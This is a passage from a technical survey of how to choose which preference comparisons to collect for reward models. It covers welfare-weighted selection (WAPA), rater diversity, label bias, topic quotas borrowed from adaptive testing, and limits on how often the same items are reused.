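The harm to personas whom entropy selection neglects also depends on the model that fills in the remaining labels, and is greatest when that model is weak. When Ding and colleagues kept the same selected questions in Roleplay but filled the gaps with the average prediction of the three larger models, entropy beat random selection for the worst-served tenth in every collection, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. In the African collection, better predictions without any revealed answers gave the worst-served tenth a score of 83.3, compared with 81.8 from revealing a random fifth of the answers and leaving the rest to the small model.

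### Writing priorities into the selection rule

Ding and colleagues propose a method of their own, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), which makes the distribution of benefits part of the objective. Let Uᵢ be persona i's score on a scale from 0 to 1. The method chooses the set of questions that maximises

J = Σ wᵢ (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ

with a logarithm in place of the power when ρ is zero. A developer can set two priorities:

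- γ is the weight of a designated group relative to everyone else. With γ = 2, each member's wᵢ is twice that of a non-member.
- ρ sets how much more an improvement counts when it goes to someone with a low score. At ρ = 1, an improvement counts the same for everyone, and lower values favour the people who are worst served.

The constant ε, which was 0.5 in the main experiments, keeps the formula well defined and softens the effect of ρ.

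The value of asking one question is approximately

gain ≈ (expected reduction in error) × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ−1)

With ρ = −5, the last factor is 1.59 times as large for a persona scoring 0.75 as for one scoring 0.85. If γ is 2 and a question would reduce the error equally for both personas, a member of the designated group takes precedence over a non-member scoring 0.75 until the member's score reaches about 0.90.

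The true error is unknown before the persona answers, so WAPA estimates it from the three larger models. If the small model predicts p and the larger models predict q on average, the expected squared error is

s = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Suppose the small model predicts 0.9 for one comparison while the larger models average 0.3. The expected error is 0.36 + 0.21 = 0.57. For a second comparison, all the models predict 0.5, so the expected error is 0.25. WAPA selects the first comparison, where the small model is probably confident and wrong, while an entropy rule would select the second, where its prediction is evenly split.

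WAPA asks the question with the largest gain, updates that persona's estimated score and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that these one-at-a-time choices maximise the estimated value of J for any given budget. The proof doesn't require the larger models' predictions to be accurate, so it doesn't guarantee that the choices maximise the true value.

With no special priorities (γ = 1 and ρ = 1), WAPA maximises the estimated average. This setting raised the average score in the four collections to around 90 and that of the worst-served tenth to between 87.1 and 87.8. Giving the worst-served priority by lowering ρ to −5 added at most 0.3 points to that tenth's score, so most of their gain came from better estimates of where the small model was wrong. The count of questions leaves out the computation needed for those estimates, and the larger models processed about 510 million tokens for the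 Roleplay experiments.

The score can lead WAPA to direct questions to people whose answers are unpredictable, even when those answers reveal nothing about what they will prefer next time. If a persona is equally likely to give either answer to a question and the small model correctly predicts 0.5, the expected error is still 0.25, and the score counts recording the answer as removing that error. The D-optimal rule has the opposite bias and avoids inconsistent raters.

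### What it costs to favour a group

To test the effect of γ, Ding and colleagues made a random tenth of the personas in each collection the priority group. Raising γ from 1 to 2, with ρ at 1, increased the group's score by 9 to 10 points. More than a third of the budget then went to about a tenth of the personas, and both the overall average score and the score of the worst-served tenth fell.

Lowering ρ to −5 at the same time limited the damage, because the rule began selecting other people as the group's scores rose. Compared with no priorities, this combination raised the group's score by about 4 points and lowered the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points. The score of the worst-served tenth fell in three of the four collections, by up to 0.6 points.

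Favouring the people who seem worst served at the start doesn't avoid the problem. When Ding and colleagues gave priority to the tenth of personas with the lowest estimated scores before asking any questions, that group improved by 3.3 to 3.8 points. But the tenth who were worst served at the end scored 0.2 to 0.6 points lower than the worst-served tenth did without the priority. Other personas, who had started slightly better off, had replaced the first group at the bottom.

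These effects nearly disappeared after training. Ding and colleagues trained the small model on the labels with DPO and tested its predictions on new comparisons. In the African and North American collections, they tried all four combinations of γ = 1 or 2 and ρ = 1 or −5. For personas in the training data, no measure varied by more than 0.13 points between settings. By comparison, replacing random or entropy selection with WAPA improved every measure by at least 0.37 points.

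Raising γ with ρ at 1 lowered the trained model's score for the priority group by 0.1 points in both collections, even though the labels were far more accurate. Each setting had a single random seed, so this difference may be chance. Still, a developer can't assume that asking a group more questions will make the final model serve it better. One possible explanation is that personas share many preferences, so the trained model applies what it learns about one to others.

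Entropy's advantage over random selection in the average score was more than a point in the labels, but after training it was less than 0.1 points for personas in the training data. For new personas, the worst-served tenth scored slightly lower under entropy than under random selection in all four collections. When Ding and colleagues replaced the small model with Llama-3.1-8B, WAPA still led, but BAL-PM fell below random selection for the average, the worst-served tenth and the priority group. BAL-PM's good results for the worst-served in the table may therefore depend on which model supplies the missing labels.

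### Choosing raters for the range of their views

Work on subjective labelling tasks had already tried choosing raters to widen the range of opinions. van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, point out that randomly chosen raters mostly supply majority views. Their alternative draws on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a fair society does the best it can for its worst-off members, who in this case are raters with minority views. After picking a text, their algorithm picks who will label it, using one of three strategies:

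- Label minority: choose the person who has most often given the label that is rarest in the data so far.
- Semantic diversity: choose the person for whom the text is least like those they have already labelled.
- Representation diversity: choose the person whose past texts and labels differ most from those of the other available raters.

All three use people's labelling history, not their demographic group. Van der Meer and colleagues cite evidence that demographic traits alone don't capture how opinions vary.

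They tested the strategies on hate speech, moral values in tweets and the safety of chatbot conversations. For the conversations, 172 people had judged whether responses were safe, with an average of 73 judgements per conversation. The team measured the distance between the model's predictions and people's labels, where zero is a perfect match. For the worst-served tenth of raters, representation diversity reduced the distance to 0.37, compared with 0.45 when raters were chosen at random. But the distance from the overall distribution of labels rose from 0.10 to 0.14.

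Results for the tweets hardly differed between strategies. Each tweet had only about four labels, so there were few people to choose from. Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that their approach needs a large and varied pool of raters. A preference project with a small team of contractors would probably gain little from it.

The label-minority strategy also changes what a prediction means. Suppose 80 per cent of people consider a response safe and 20 per cent don't, and the strategy seeks out doubters until the labels are evenly split. A model fitted to these labels may predict a 50 per cent chance that a person considers the response safe. That prediction gives the two opinions equal weight but misstates how many people hold each one.

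Ding and colleagues describe two more recent methods, both from 2026. *Whom to Query for What*, by some of the same researchers, selects respondents and questions together, using information gain and the propagation of responses to find the people whose answers would reveal the most. Mahbub, Pei and Feng, in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, instead put uncertain questions to personas that the model represents poorly. They then use the answers to constrain a coherent set of labels that steers a language model through its prompt.

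### Fairness rules and biased answers

Similar methods exist for ordinary classifiers, which predict a label such as whether a job applicant is suitable. Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dataset with few women. If the selection rule never picks women, each round of labelling can widen the accuracy gap between women and men. Their method, FALCON, starts from a fairness measure the user chooses, works out which group needs more labels to satisfy it, and updates the choice of group as labels come in. Its best fairness scores were 1.8 to 4.5 times those of the next-best method.

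FALCON keeps some of the labels it collects out of training, which would be harmful in preference learning. If the user wants women and men to receive positive predictions equally often, and women currently receive fewer, FALCON requests labels for women but doesn't train on the negative ones. The equivalent with preference data would be to ask a group for its opinion and set aside the answers that work against the goal. The fitted model would then no longer reflect what the group prefers, because the answers were selected by their content. A goal of equal error rates suits preference learning better, because both positive and negative labels from the group with more errors can help meet it.

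Asking more questions about a neglected group helps only if the answers are sound. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define label bias as recorded labels differing from the quantity of interest more often for one group than for another. They cite evidence that annotators are more likely to mark tweets as offensive if they appear to be in African American English. In experiments with simulated and real data, they found that collecting more biased labels could make a model more biased. Fairness constraints that relied on the same labels didn't necessarily solve the problem.

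Such a constraint can direct questions to the wrong group. Suppose raters wrongly call a quarter of the messages in one dialect rude, and the model learns to do the same. Its accuracy on this dialect is 100 per cent when measured against the raters' labels, but its true accuracy is 75 per cent. If the model is 90 per cent accurate on a second dialect, whose labels are correct, a rule that helps the group with the lower measured accuracy will collect more labels for the second dialect. Li and colleagues found this kind of misidentification in their experiments.

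Whether a preference can be biased in this sense depends on what the developer wants to learn. If the aim is to find out what raters like, their answers can be wrong only through carelessness. But if raters stand in for other people, such as patients who will use a medical assistant, they may systematically misjudge what some of those people want. Li and colleagues stress that data alone can't reveal label bias, because the definition refers to a quantity nobody has recorded. To check for it in the medical example, a developer would have to ask some of the patients what they want.

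### Proportional, equal or worst-off first

A developer has to decide how to divide the questions between groups, and different ideas of fairness lead to very different answers. Suppose 80 per cent of users belong to group A, whose members have β = 2, and 20 per cent to group B, whose members have β = 1. The developer has 1,000 questions and wants to estimate, separately for each group, the gap between two responses that both groups find about equally good. The standard error is one over the square root of the total information:

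| Goal | Answers from A | Answers from B | Standard error for A | Standard error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most information in total | 1,000 | 0 | 0.03 | no estimate |
| Proportional to users | 800 | 200 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Equal numbers | 500 | 500 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Worst-off first | 200 | 800 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Group B answers less consistently, so maximizing total information would mean asking it no questions, while learning both groups' preferences equally well would mean asking it four fifths of the questions.

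Proportional collection assumes that every user should have equal influence. It suits a single reward model for everyone, because the answers already match the target mix of people. But the model learns least about small groups. A group that makes up 1 per cent of users would get only ten of every 1,000 questions.

A developer who asks every group the same number of questions assumes that groups, rather than individuals, deserve an equal say. The result depends on how the developer defines the groups. If there are two groups, A and B, and the developer splits B into two by language, B's share of the questions rises from a half to two thirds, although nobody's preferences have changed.

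Putting the worst-off first assumes that the people the model serves worst have the strongest claim to the next question. In the table, this means equalising the standard errors. In WAPA, it means a strongly negative ρ. Ding and colleagues show that if only one set of questions maximises the lowest score, the rule chooses that set at low enough values of ρ, whatever weight the developer gave to a designated group. The approach needs a reliable measure of who is worst served, and biased answers can distort that measure. It can also spend most of the budget on a few people whose preferences are hard to learn.

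How much these choices matter depends on the reward model. If the model has a term for each group, or is fitted with importance weights, the extra answers from group B only make the estimate for B more precise. Otherwise, asking group B more questions to reduce its standard error would also give B, a fifth of the users, more influence on the model than all other users combined.

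## Keeping topics and preference dimensions in proportion

Even well-chosen raters can answer only the questions they are given. A selection rule ranks only the pairs in its pool, so if no pair compares a religious response with a secular one, the data can't show which kind people prefer, whatever the rule. Keeping the data in proportion therefore starts with choosing which pairs go into the pool.

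### A pool with real differences in it

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that language models' responses differ much less in values than people's preferences do. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. The researchers had chosen three of the four to express different values.

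The analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religious belief, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. In every country, people's preferences varied widely on both. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their scores fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side, a range that covers only 41 per cent of people's scores.

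Most preference datasets draw each candidate response independently. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four such responses included at least one expressing traditional values, and 30 per cent included at least one expressing survival values. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues instead had one model write all four responses at once and told it to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely in the same set. The shares rose to 60 per cent for traditional values and 53 per cent for survival values, although the instruction named neither.

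They then tested whether this changes what a model can learn. Using prompts from PRISM, they had GPT-4o choose whichever response was closer to a given value, trained two Llama models on those choices, and had GPT-4o compare the trained models' responses with the original models'. The trained models won only about half the time when the candidate responses were drawn independently, even from 21 different models. They won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time when the candidates were negatively correlated responses from a single model. So the independently drawn responses lacked the comparisons needed to learn these values. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice or welcome the change.

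Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. At the start of each conversation, raters chose among three responses written together and one ordinary Llama response. At least ten raters judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how preferences differ on the same prompt.

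A pool like this makes it possible to ask about tradition or security, but the selection rule still determines how often anyone does.

### Why exams don't select on information alone

The basic adaptive algorithm selects questions without regard to their topic (Antal, Erős and Imre, 2010, *Computerized adaptive testing*). A student might, for example, get too many questions on the muscular system and too few on the digestive system (Hendrickson, 2025, *Module 25 Multi stage Testing*). In a mathematics test, one person might get only arithmetic and another only geometry, which would make their scores hard to compare. A licensing exam that misses required topics could also face legal challenges (Song, 2010, *The Effect of Fitting a Unidimensional IRT Model to Multidimensional Data*).

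The imbalance can be large. *A Method for Severely Constrained Item Selection in Adaptive Testing* (Stocking and Swanson, 1993) simulated a 27-question verbal test that was supposed to contain six analogies and five sentence completions. When the simulation chose questions mainly for how much information they provided, the average test had 0.9 analogies and 9.5 sentence completions. In a typical group, every simulated examinee received the wrong number of analogies.

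### Four ways to control the content

Psychometricians call the remedy content balancing, which means holding an adaptive test to fixed shares of topics. The simplest widely used version is one that Kingsbury and Zara proposed in 1989. Yasuda, Hull and colleagues (2024), in *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory*, apply it to a 30-question test of Newtonian mechanics. They copy the shares of the full test: 33 per cent on kinds of forces, 27 on Newton's first law, 17 on kinematics, 13 on the third law and 10 on the second. After the first question, the procedure repeats three steps:

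1. Calculate each topic's share of the questions asked so far.
2. Find the topic furthest below its target share. If several topics have had no questions yet, pick one of them at random.
3. Ask the most informative unused question on that topic.

If the first question is about kinds of forces, the next four come from the other topics. Each topic then has 20 per cent of the questions, and kinds of forces is furthest below its target, so the sixth question comes from that topic. Leung, Chang and Hau (2003), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, compared this procedure with two variants and found no systematic difference in how efficiently the three measured ability.

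Fixed shares work well when each question belongs to exactly one category. Stocking and Swanson's test had 41 content constraints, covering subject matter, question format and other features, and one question could count towards several of them. Their weighted deviations method treats the constraints as goals:

1. For each unused question, calculate how far the test would be from each goal if that question joined it.
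2. Multiply each deviation by a weight for that goal's importance, and add them up.
3. Ask the question with the smallest total.

Information is one of the goals, and its target is set too high to reach, so a more informative question falls short by less. The method chooses the question with the lowest weighted sum of deviations. If the information target is 1, a political pair might provide 0.25 and a medical pair 0.21, but the political pair would exceed its topic's limit by one. With a weight of 15 on information and 1 on the limit, the political pair's total is 15 × 0.75 + 1 = 12.25 and the medical pair's is 15 × 0.79 = 11.85, so the method chooses the medical pair. With a weight of 30 on information, the totals are 23.5 and 23.7, so it chooses the political pair and exceeds the limit.

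Breaches can also affect some people more than others. In Stocking and Swanson's simulation, 65 per cent of a typical group got the wrong number of antonym questions about human relations. Many people of above-average ability got three or four where the limit was two, probably because those questions suited their level. In preference learning, a soft limit would similarly tend to fail on the topics that the selection rule scores as most informative, which is where the developer most needs it.

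A third approach selects bundles of questions, called testlets, instead of single questions. A specialist can check the content of each bundle beforehand, and the algorithm then chooses among bundles. Choosing whole bundles loses much of the benefit of adaptive selection. Stocking and Swanson cite a comparison in which testlets needed 4 to 10 times as many questions as Kingsbury and Zara's procedure to reach the same precision.

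### Planning the whole test before each question

All these methods build the test without first checking that they can finish it within the constraints. Suppose two questions remain. One must be medical and one political, and one must be in English and one in Hindi. The pool has a medical pair in English with an information value of 0.25, a medical pair in Hindi with 0.24, and a political pair in English with 0.22. A rule that selects the most informative pair first will select the medical pair in English, and the test then can't be completed because the pool has no political pair in Hindi. The only valid plan is to use the medical pair in Hindi and the political pair in English.

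van der Linden and Reese, in *A model for optimal constrained adaptive testing*, avoid such dead ends with what testers call a shadow test:

1. Assemble a complete test that contains the questions already asked, meets every constraint, and has the most information at the current ability estimate.
2. Ask the most informative question in it that the person hasn't yet answered.
3. Update the estimate, return the unasked questions to the pool and assemble a new test.

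The person never sees the rest of the planned test, hence the name. Since every planned test meets the constraints, so does the final one.

For comparison pairs, the first step is a small integer program. Let zᵢ be 1 if pair i is in the plan and 0 if it isn't, and let Iᵢ be its information. With a budget of N questions, n_c of them from region c, the program is:

maximise Σ Iᵢ zᵢ

subject to

- Σ zᵢ = N
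- Σ zᵢ over the pairs in region c = n_c, for every region c
- zᵢ = 1 for every pair already asked
- zᵢ = 0 or 1 for every pair

A developer can replace an exact number with an upper or lower limit, or add lines for language, length or rater group. The developer has to know the budget in advance.

van der Linden (2005), in *Capitalization on item calibration error in computer adaptive testing*, compared shadow tests with weighted deviations on an adaptive version of the US Law School Admission Test. Weighted deviations broke some of the constraints and also gave less accurate ability estimates. The extra computation is small for exams. van der Linden and Jiang (2020), in *A Shadow-Test Approach to Adaptive Item Calibration*, used a pool of 300 questions, and assembling a plan and picking the next question took about 0.05 seconds on average. A pool of comparison pairs may be far larger, but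 a pipeline that asks questions in batches needs to solve the program only once per batch.

### A hundred queries in three regions

Suppose a developer can ask 100 questions and wants 50 per cent on medical advice, 30 per cent on writing help and 20 per cent on politics. The pool has 80 political pairs and several hundred pairs on each of the other two topics. The model's predicted probability p that one response is preferred to the other is 0.5 for every political pair, 0.7 for every medical pair and 0.8 for every writing pair. The two responses in each pair differ by one unit of brevity, so an answer's information about the weight on brevity is p(1 − p). For simplicity, the predictions stay fixed throughout.

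| Region | Information per answer | Questions, unconstrained | Questions, constrained | Standard error, unconstrained | Standard error, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.21 | 20 | 50 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Writing help | 0.16 | 0 | 30 | no estimate | 0.46 |
| Politics | 0.25 | 80 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The unconstrained rule selects all 80 political questions and then 20 medical ones, which gives a total information of 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.21 = 24.2. The constrained rule gives 50 × 0.21 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.25 = 20.3. The constraint reduces the total by 3.9 units, or 16 per cent, and making up the loss would take about 19 more questions in the same proportions.

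Whether that loss matters depends on the reward model. If one weight on brevity applies to all three regions, total information is the right measure, and the constraint raises the standard error from 0.20 to 0.22. If each region has its own weight, which is the assumption behind the table's standard errors, the total is misleading because the unconstrained rule collects more information overall but none about writing help.

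If the categories don't overlap and the pool is deep enough, Kingsbury and Zara's procedure and the shadow test both select the most informative 50, 30 and 20 pairs. So a developer with three topics and no other constraints doesn't need an integer program.

### How much precision constraints cost

Stocking and Swanson estimated a reliability of 0.94 for their verbal test with few constraints and 0.91 with all of them. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. By the standard formula relating reliability to length, the fully constrained test would need to be about 50% longer to reach 0.94. With 27 questions, it still matched the average reliability of recent 85-question paper tests. It also used 295 questions from the pool, while the version with few constraints used 144.

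Yasuda and colleagues simulated students who took nine short physics tests during a course. They added content balancing together with a cap on how often each student could see the same question. The table shows the typical error in estimated ability, on a scale where students' abilities have a standard deviation of 1:

| Questions per test | No constraints | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.277 | 0.317 |
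| 10 | 0.249 | 0.269 |
| 15 | 0.233 | 0.233 |

Without constraints, four questions with high discrimination appeared in nearly every five-question test. Adding content balancing and a cap on how often each question could appear raised the error by 14 per cent with five questions and 8 per cent with ten. With 15 questions, the cap allowed a question to appear in all nine tests, so only content balancing constrained which questions were selected, and it did not measurably increase the error. The cap may account for much of the increase in shorter tests.

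Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai (2011), in *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, also combined the two kinds of control. They simulated a pass-or-fail test that stops once the answers are decisive, or after 50 questions. The constrained version first took the 80, 60 and 60 most informative questions from three categories, then drew 20, 15 and 15 of them at random. This kept the categories at 40, 30 and 30 per cent and meant that at most a quarter of examinees would see any given question. During the test, each question came from the category whose share was furthest from its target.

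The average length of the best-performing test rose from 24.5 to 29.8 questions for people at the lowest ability that counts as a clear pass, and from 12.6 to 17.6 for much stronger candidates. The test also failed fewer people at the highest ability that counts as a clear fail, 48 per cent compared with 59 per cent before. But Bartroff and colleagues had assigned questions to the three categories at random, so the categories should have been about equally informative, and balancing them should have had little effect on performance. Most of the decline probably came from the random draw that limited each question's use.

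Song's results suggest that constraints can even improve precision when the fitted model is too simple. In her simulations, questions drew on two or three abilities, but the fitted model had only one. Three methods of content balancing matched or beat selection on information alone, especially when topics differed in difficulty. This may be because, according to an earlier finding Song cites, questions that best match the blend of abilities on the fitted scale appear to discriminate most. Selecting on information alone therefore favors those questions over the rest. A reward model that gives each response one score has a similar weakness when people weigh several qualities.

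These simulations suggest that setting topic shares does little harm when the pool has good questions on every topic, and that capping single questions does more harm. None of the simulations used preference data.

### Regions can be labelled, dimensions have to be inferred

A content region is a property of the prompt, so a developer can label it before anyone writes a response. A preference dimension depends on how the two responses differ, so a person or a model has to judge every pair. On Zhang and colleagues' hand-labelled PRISM pairs, GPT-4o correctly identified which response was closer to a given value for 86 per cent of pairs on one dimension and 78 per cent on the other.

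Such error rates can undermine a quota for a rare contrast. Suppose one pair in ten differs in caution, and a labelling model labels 80 per cent of pairs correctly, whether or not they differ. Out of 100 pairs, it flags 8 of the 10 that differ and 18 of the 90 that don't. A quota of 20 caution questions drawn from the flagged pairs would contain only about six pairs that actually differ in caution. Checking a sample of flagged pairs by hand would reveal the problem before the query budget is used up.

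Dimensions also overlap, because two responses can differ in caution, warmth and length at once. Kingsbury and Zara's procedure can't handle this, but a shadow test can. Let cᵢ and lᵢ be the differences in caution and length between the two responses in pair i. A developer can require

Σ cᵢ² zᵢ ≥ b

so that the plan contains enough contrast in caution, and

−d ≤ Σ cᵢ lᵢ zᵢ ≤ d

so that pairs where the more cautious response is longer roughly balance pairs where it is shorter. Without the second constraint, the more cautious response could be the longer one in every pair, leaving the two weights inseparable. Both constraints remain linear in zᵢ, because cᵢ and lᵢ are fixed numbers for each pair.

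*Multidimensional adaptive testing with constraints on test content* extends shadow tests to exams that measure several abilities, some of interest to the tester and others a nuisance. Similarly, for a developer who wants to know how much people value caution, response length is often a nuisance.

An exam applies its constraints to each person's test, whereas a reward model learns from answers pooled across raters. If only the pool is balanced, all 50 medical answers could come from one group of raters and all 20 political answers from another. Preventing this requires setting a share for each group within each region. Three regions and 14 groups make 42 combinations, and 100 questions allow only two or three for each, so a small project has to decide which combinations matter most.

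### Who sets the shares

In Stocking and Swanson's study, test specialists wrote the constraints and chose their weights, then revised both after each simulation until the test met its goals for content and precision. The specialists had an existing paper test to copy, as did Yasuda and colleagues. Van der Linden and Jiang consider such constraints more important to a test's validity than its statistical settings.

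A reward model usually has no such predecessor. Usage records are an obvious substitute, but they give little weight to rare prompts with serious consequences, such as questions about an overdose. Community Alignment combines opening prompts written by its researchers, to see how people differ on the same question, with others written by raters, to reflect real use. Whoever sets the shares is judging what the model is for, and publishing the shares would let users and outside reviewers challenge that judgement.

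The best shares of questions can differ from the target mix. If each region has its own weight and the goal is to minimise the average squared error across actual use, each region's number of questions should be proportional to the square root of the ratio of its target share to its information per answer. In the 100-query example, this gives 41 medical, 36 writing and 23 political questions. This allocation's average squared error is only about 3 per cent lower than that of a 50, 30 and 20 split, so the simpler split works nearly as well.

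### Quotas on settled regions

A more serious objection is that quotas waste questions on regions where the model's estimates are already precise. Suppose earlier rounds have provided 50 units of information about the medical weight, for a standard error of 0.14. Fifty more medical questions would reduce it only to 0.13. If the developer instead asked those 50 questions about writing help, on top of the 30 already planned, the standard error there would fall from 0.46 to 0.28. The objection holds here, and counting answers from all rounds towards the quotas would avoid some of the waste.

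However, a region may look settled only because every version of the reward model makes the same mistake about it. Continuing to ask a few questions there provides a check. The proportions also matter whenever regions that need different weights have to share one, as in the earlier example where the mix of factual and emotional prompts reversed the sign of the weight on brevity. Dropping a region because its estimate seems precise then lets the other regions pull the shared weight away from the value that region needs.

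Minimum shares are a reasonable compromise. Van der Linden and Jiang suggest temporarily raising the minimums for categories in which an exam is running short of calibrated questions, and a preference project could do the same for neglected regions. In the 100-query example, a developer might guarantee each region half its target share, or 25 medical, 15 writing and 10 political questions, and let the information rule assign the other 50, which would all go to politics. Total information would be 22.65, so the loss would fall from 16 to 6 per cent. But 60 per cent of the answers would then be about politics, three times its target share, and a developer using a model with a shared weight would need importance weights to restore the intended balance.

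## Limiting how often the same comparisons are used

A quota fixes how many questions a topic gets but not which ones, and a rule that ranks items by information keeps choosing the same few. Eggen (2001), in *Overexposure and underexposure of items in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated an adaptive mathematics test with a pool of 680 items. When the computer always picked the most informative item, it used only 226 items. One item appeared in 68 per cent of tests, and 19 appeared in more than 40 per cent. Only about 100 of the roughly 450 unused items were too hard for this test.

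The cause is that the information formula, a²p(1 − p), squares the discrimination, a. An item with a = 2 provides up to 1 unit of information, while an item with a = 1 provides at most 0.25. The sharper item provides more information than a perfectly matched item with a = 1 for anyone whose ability is within 1.3 units of the sharper item's difficulty. If abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the sharper item is of average difficulty, that range includes 81 per cent of examinees.

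For comparison pairs, the formula also squares the difference between the two responses' features, so a few prompts whose responses have very different features can rank highest round after round.

Exam designers first worried about overusing items because of cheating. Eggen explains that an item many people have seen soon stops being confidential, while the money spent on writing an unused item is wasted. A comparison pair has no right answer to leak, but *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)*, which examines a questionnaire about health and quality of life, suggests that heavy use of a few items may be worrying "regardless of the issue of test security". One reason is that those items may rank highest by chance.

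### Overestimated items rise to the top

Test makers estimate each item's discrimination from earlier test takers' answers, a step called calibration. These estimates contain errors, so selecting items with high estimates favours those whose discrimination was overestimated. Psychometricians call this capitalization on chance. It works like the winner's curse in the conjoint studies, but here the errors are in the items' estimated discrimination.

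Suppose every item in a pool has a true discrimination of 1, but calibration estimates half of them at 0.8 and half at 1.2. An adaptive rule picks only the items estimated at 1.2, so it overstates the information each one provides by a factor of 1.2² = 1.44. Random selection overstates the information by only 4 per cent on average, because the squares 0.64 and 1.44 average 1.04.

*Computerized Adaptive Testing: The Capitalization on Chance Problem* (Olea, Barrada and colleagues, 2012) summarises van der Linden and Glas's pioneering 2000 study of this effect. Items calibrated on small samples appeared more often at every ability level, especially when the sample was only 250 people. Items with below-average discrimination hardly ever appeared. The pattern held for tests of 40 items and under several selection rules and scoring methods. The average error in ability estimates was higher when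 a 20-item test drew on a pool of 1,200 items than when the pool was smaller relative to the test.

Olea and colleagues then ran a larger simulation, based on a real adaptive test of written English. They generated pools of 197 and 788 items and calibrated them on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 simulated people. They gave tests of 20, 30 and 40 items to 1,000 simulated people at each of nine ability levels, choosing the items either adaptively or at random. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.99 for difficulty, but for discrimination it was about 0.73 with a sample of 500 and 0.83 with 1,000.

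In the random tests, calibration had overestimated the discrimination of about half the items, as expected. In 20-item adaptive tests with the larger pool and a sample of 500, the share of overestimated items exceeded 90 per cent at some middle ability levels. For abilities between −1 and 2, the adaptive tests overstated their information by 12 to 24 per cent with a sample of 1,000, and by about 30 per cent with a sample of 500. The largest overstatement was close to 40 per cent, which makes the reported standard error about 15 per cent too small. In the random tests, the overstatement was much smaller and affected fewer ability levels.

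The adaptive test's ability estimates were nearly unbiased. They were more accurate than those from random tests, but by less than the adaptive test's reported precision implied. The overstated precision matters most when a test stops once its standard error falls below a threshold, because it will stop too early. A developer who collects comparisons until the reward model's estimated uncertainty reaches a target could also stop too early.

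Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, found more serious harm with calibration samples as small as 100. Ignoring calibration error biased ability estimates by up to 40 per cent of a standard deviation. Their best remedy, a Bayesian method, keeps many plausible values for each item's parameters, averages each item's information over those values when choosing an item, and uses the same values when estimating ability. In the most extreme cases, it reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

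Averaging alone makes an uncertain item look better, so it can't be the whole explanation for the improvement. If an item's discrimination is 1.2 with a standard error of 0.3, its square averages 1.2² + 0.3² = 1.53 instead of 1.44. The Bayesian version also calibrated the items with a model that pulls extreme estimates towards the pool's average, and this probably accounts for part of the improvement.

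Another approach checks the chosen items against fresh estimates. Van der Linden and Glas (2001), in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, treat adaptive testing as picking the best subset from noisy candidates, and propose a form of cross-validation. Olea and colleagues describe a related method that Willse tested in 2002. It calibrates the item pool twice, using one set of estimates to choose items and the other to score people and calculate the information.

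The same error can occur with reward models. Suppose every pair in a pool has the same true level of model disagreement, and a developer estimates it from five ensemble members whose predictions vary independently around the same average, following a normal distribution. The 1 per cent of pairs with the highest estimates will appear at least 3.3 times as uncertain as they are. A second ensemble, trained from different random starting points, would on average score those pairs no higher than the rest of the pool.

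The error should not last as long as it does in an exam, where an item overrated by chance keeps its calibrated values and stays at the top of the selection ranking. When developers refit a reward model, the new answers usually lower an overrated pair's score. This limits the waste to about one batch, unless the answers fail to reduce the model's uncertainty.

### Methods of exposure control

An item's exposure rate is the share of test takers who see it. Test designers use several methods to lower this rate for popular items. The simplest is to pick at random among the few most informative items. Sharpnack, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *BanditCAT and AutoIRT*, point out that this method needs no running count of how often each item has appeared, so many servers can apply it independently. For Duolingo's practice English test, they use a variant that adds random noise to each item's estimated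 discrimination before ranking the items.

Picking at random among the top few questions may not spread their use much, because people with similar ability estimates have nearly the same top few. When Antal and colleagues simulated 100 tests with a pool of 171 items, choosing at random from the ten best items reduced the standard deviation of the items' usage counts only from 17.7 to 14.8.

The Sympson-Hetter method, from 1985, sets an explicit cap. It separates selecting an item from administering it, and gives each item a probability k of being shown once the rule has selected it:

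1. Choose a cap r on the exposure rate.
2. Simulate a large number of tests with k = 1 for every item, and record how often the rule selects each one.
3. For each item whose selection rate exceeds r, set k to r divided by that rate. Leave k at 1 for the others.
4. Simulate again with the new values. When the random draw rejects an item, the computer moves on to the next best. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the highest exposure rate is close to r.

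Suppose the cap is 20 per cent and the rule selects an item for 80 per cent of people. Then k = 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. In 1,000 tests, the rule selects the item 800 times and the computer shows it about 200 times. In the other 600 tests, the next best item replaces it. If the replacement is the same item each time, and the rule was already selecting that item in 150 other tests, its selection rate rises to 75 per cent and its k must be about 0.27. Because limiting one item changes how often others are selected, the method requires repeated simulation.

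Sympson-Hetter does little for an item that the rule never selects. Such an item already has k = 1, but its selection rate is zero, so it still goes unused. It can appear only if the cap blocks enough of the items that the rule ranks above it. In Eggen's simulation, a cap of 35 per cent brought only about 20 more items into use and left 63 per cent of the pool unused. According to Olea and colleagues, van der Linden and Glas also found that Sympson-Hetter only partly reduced capitalization on chance.

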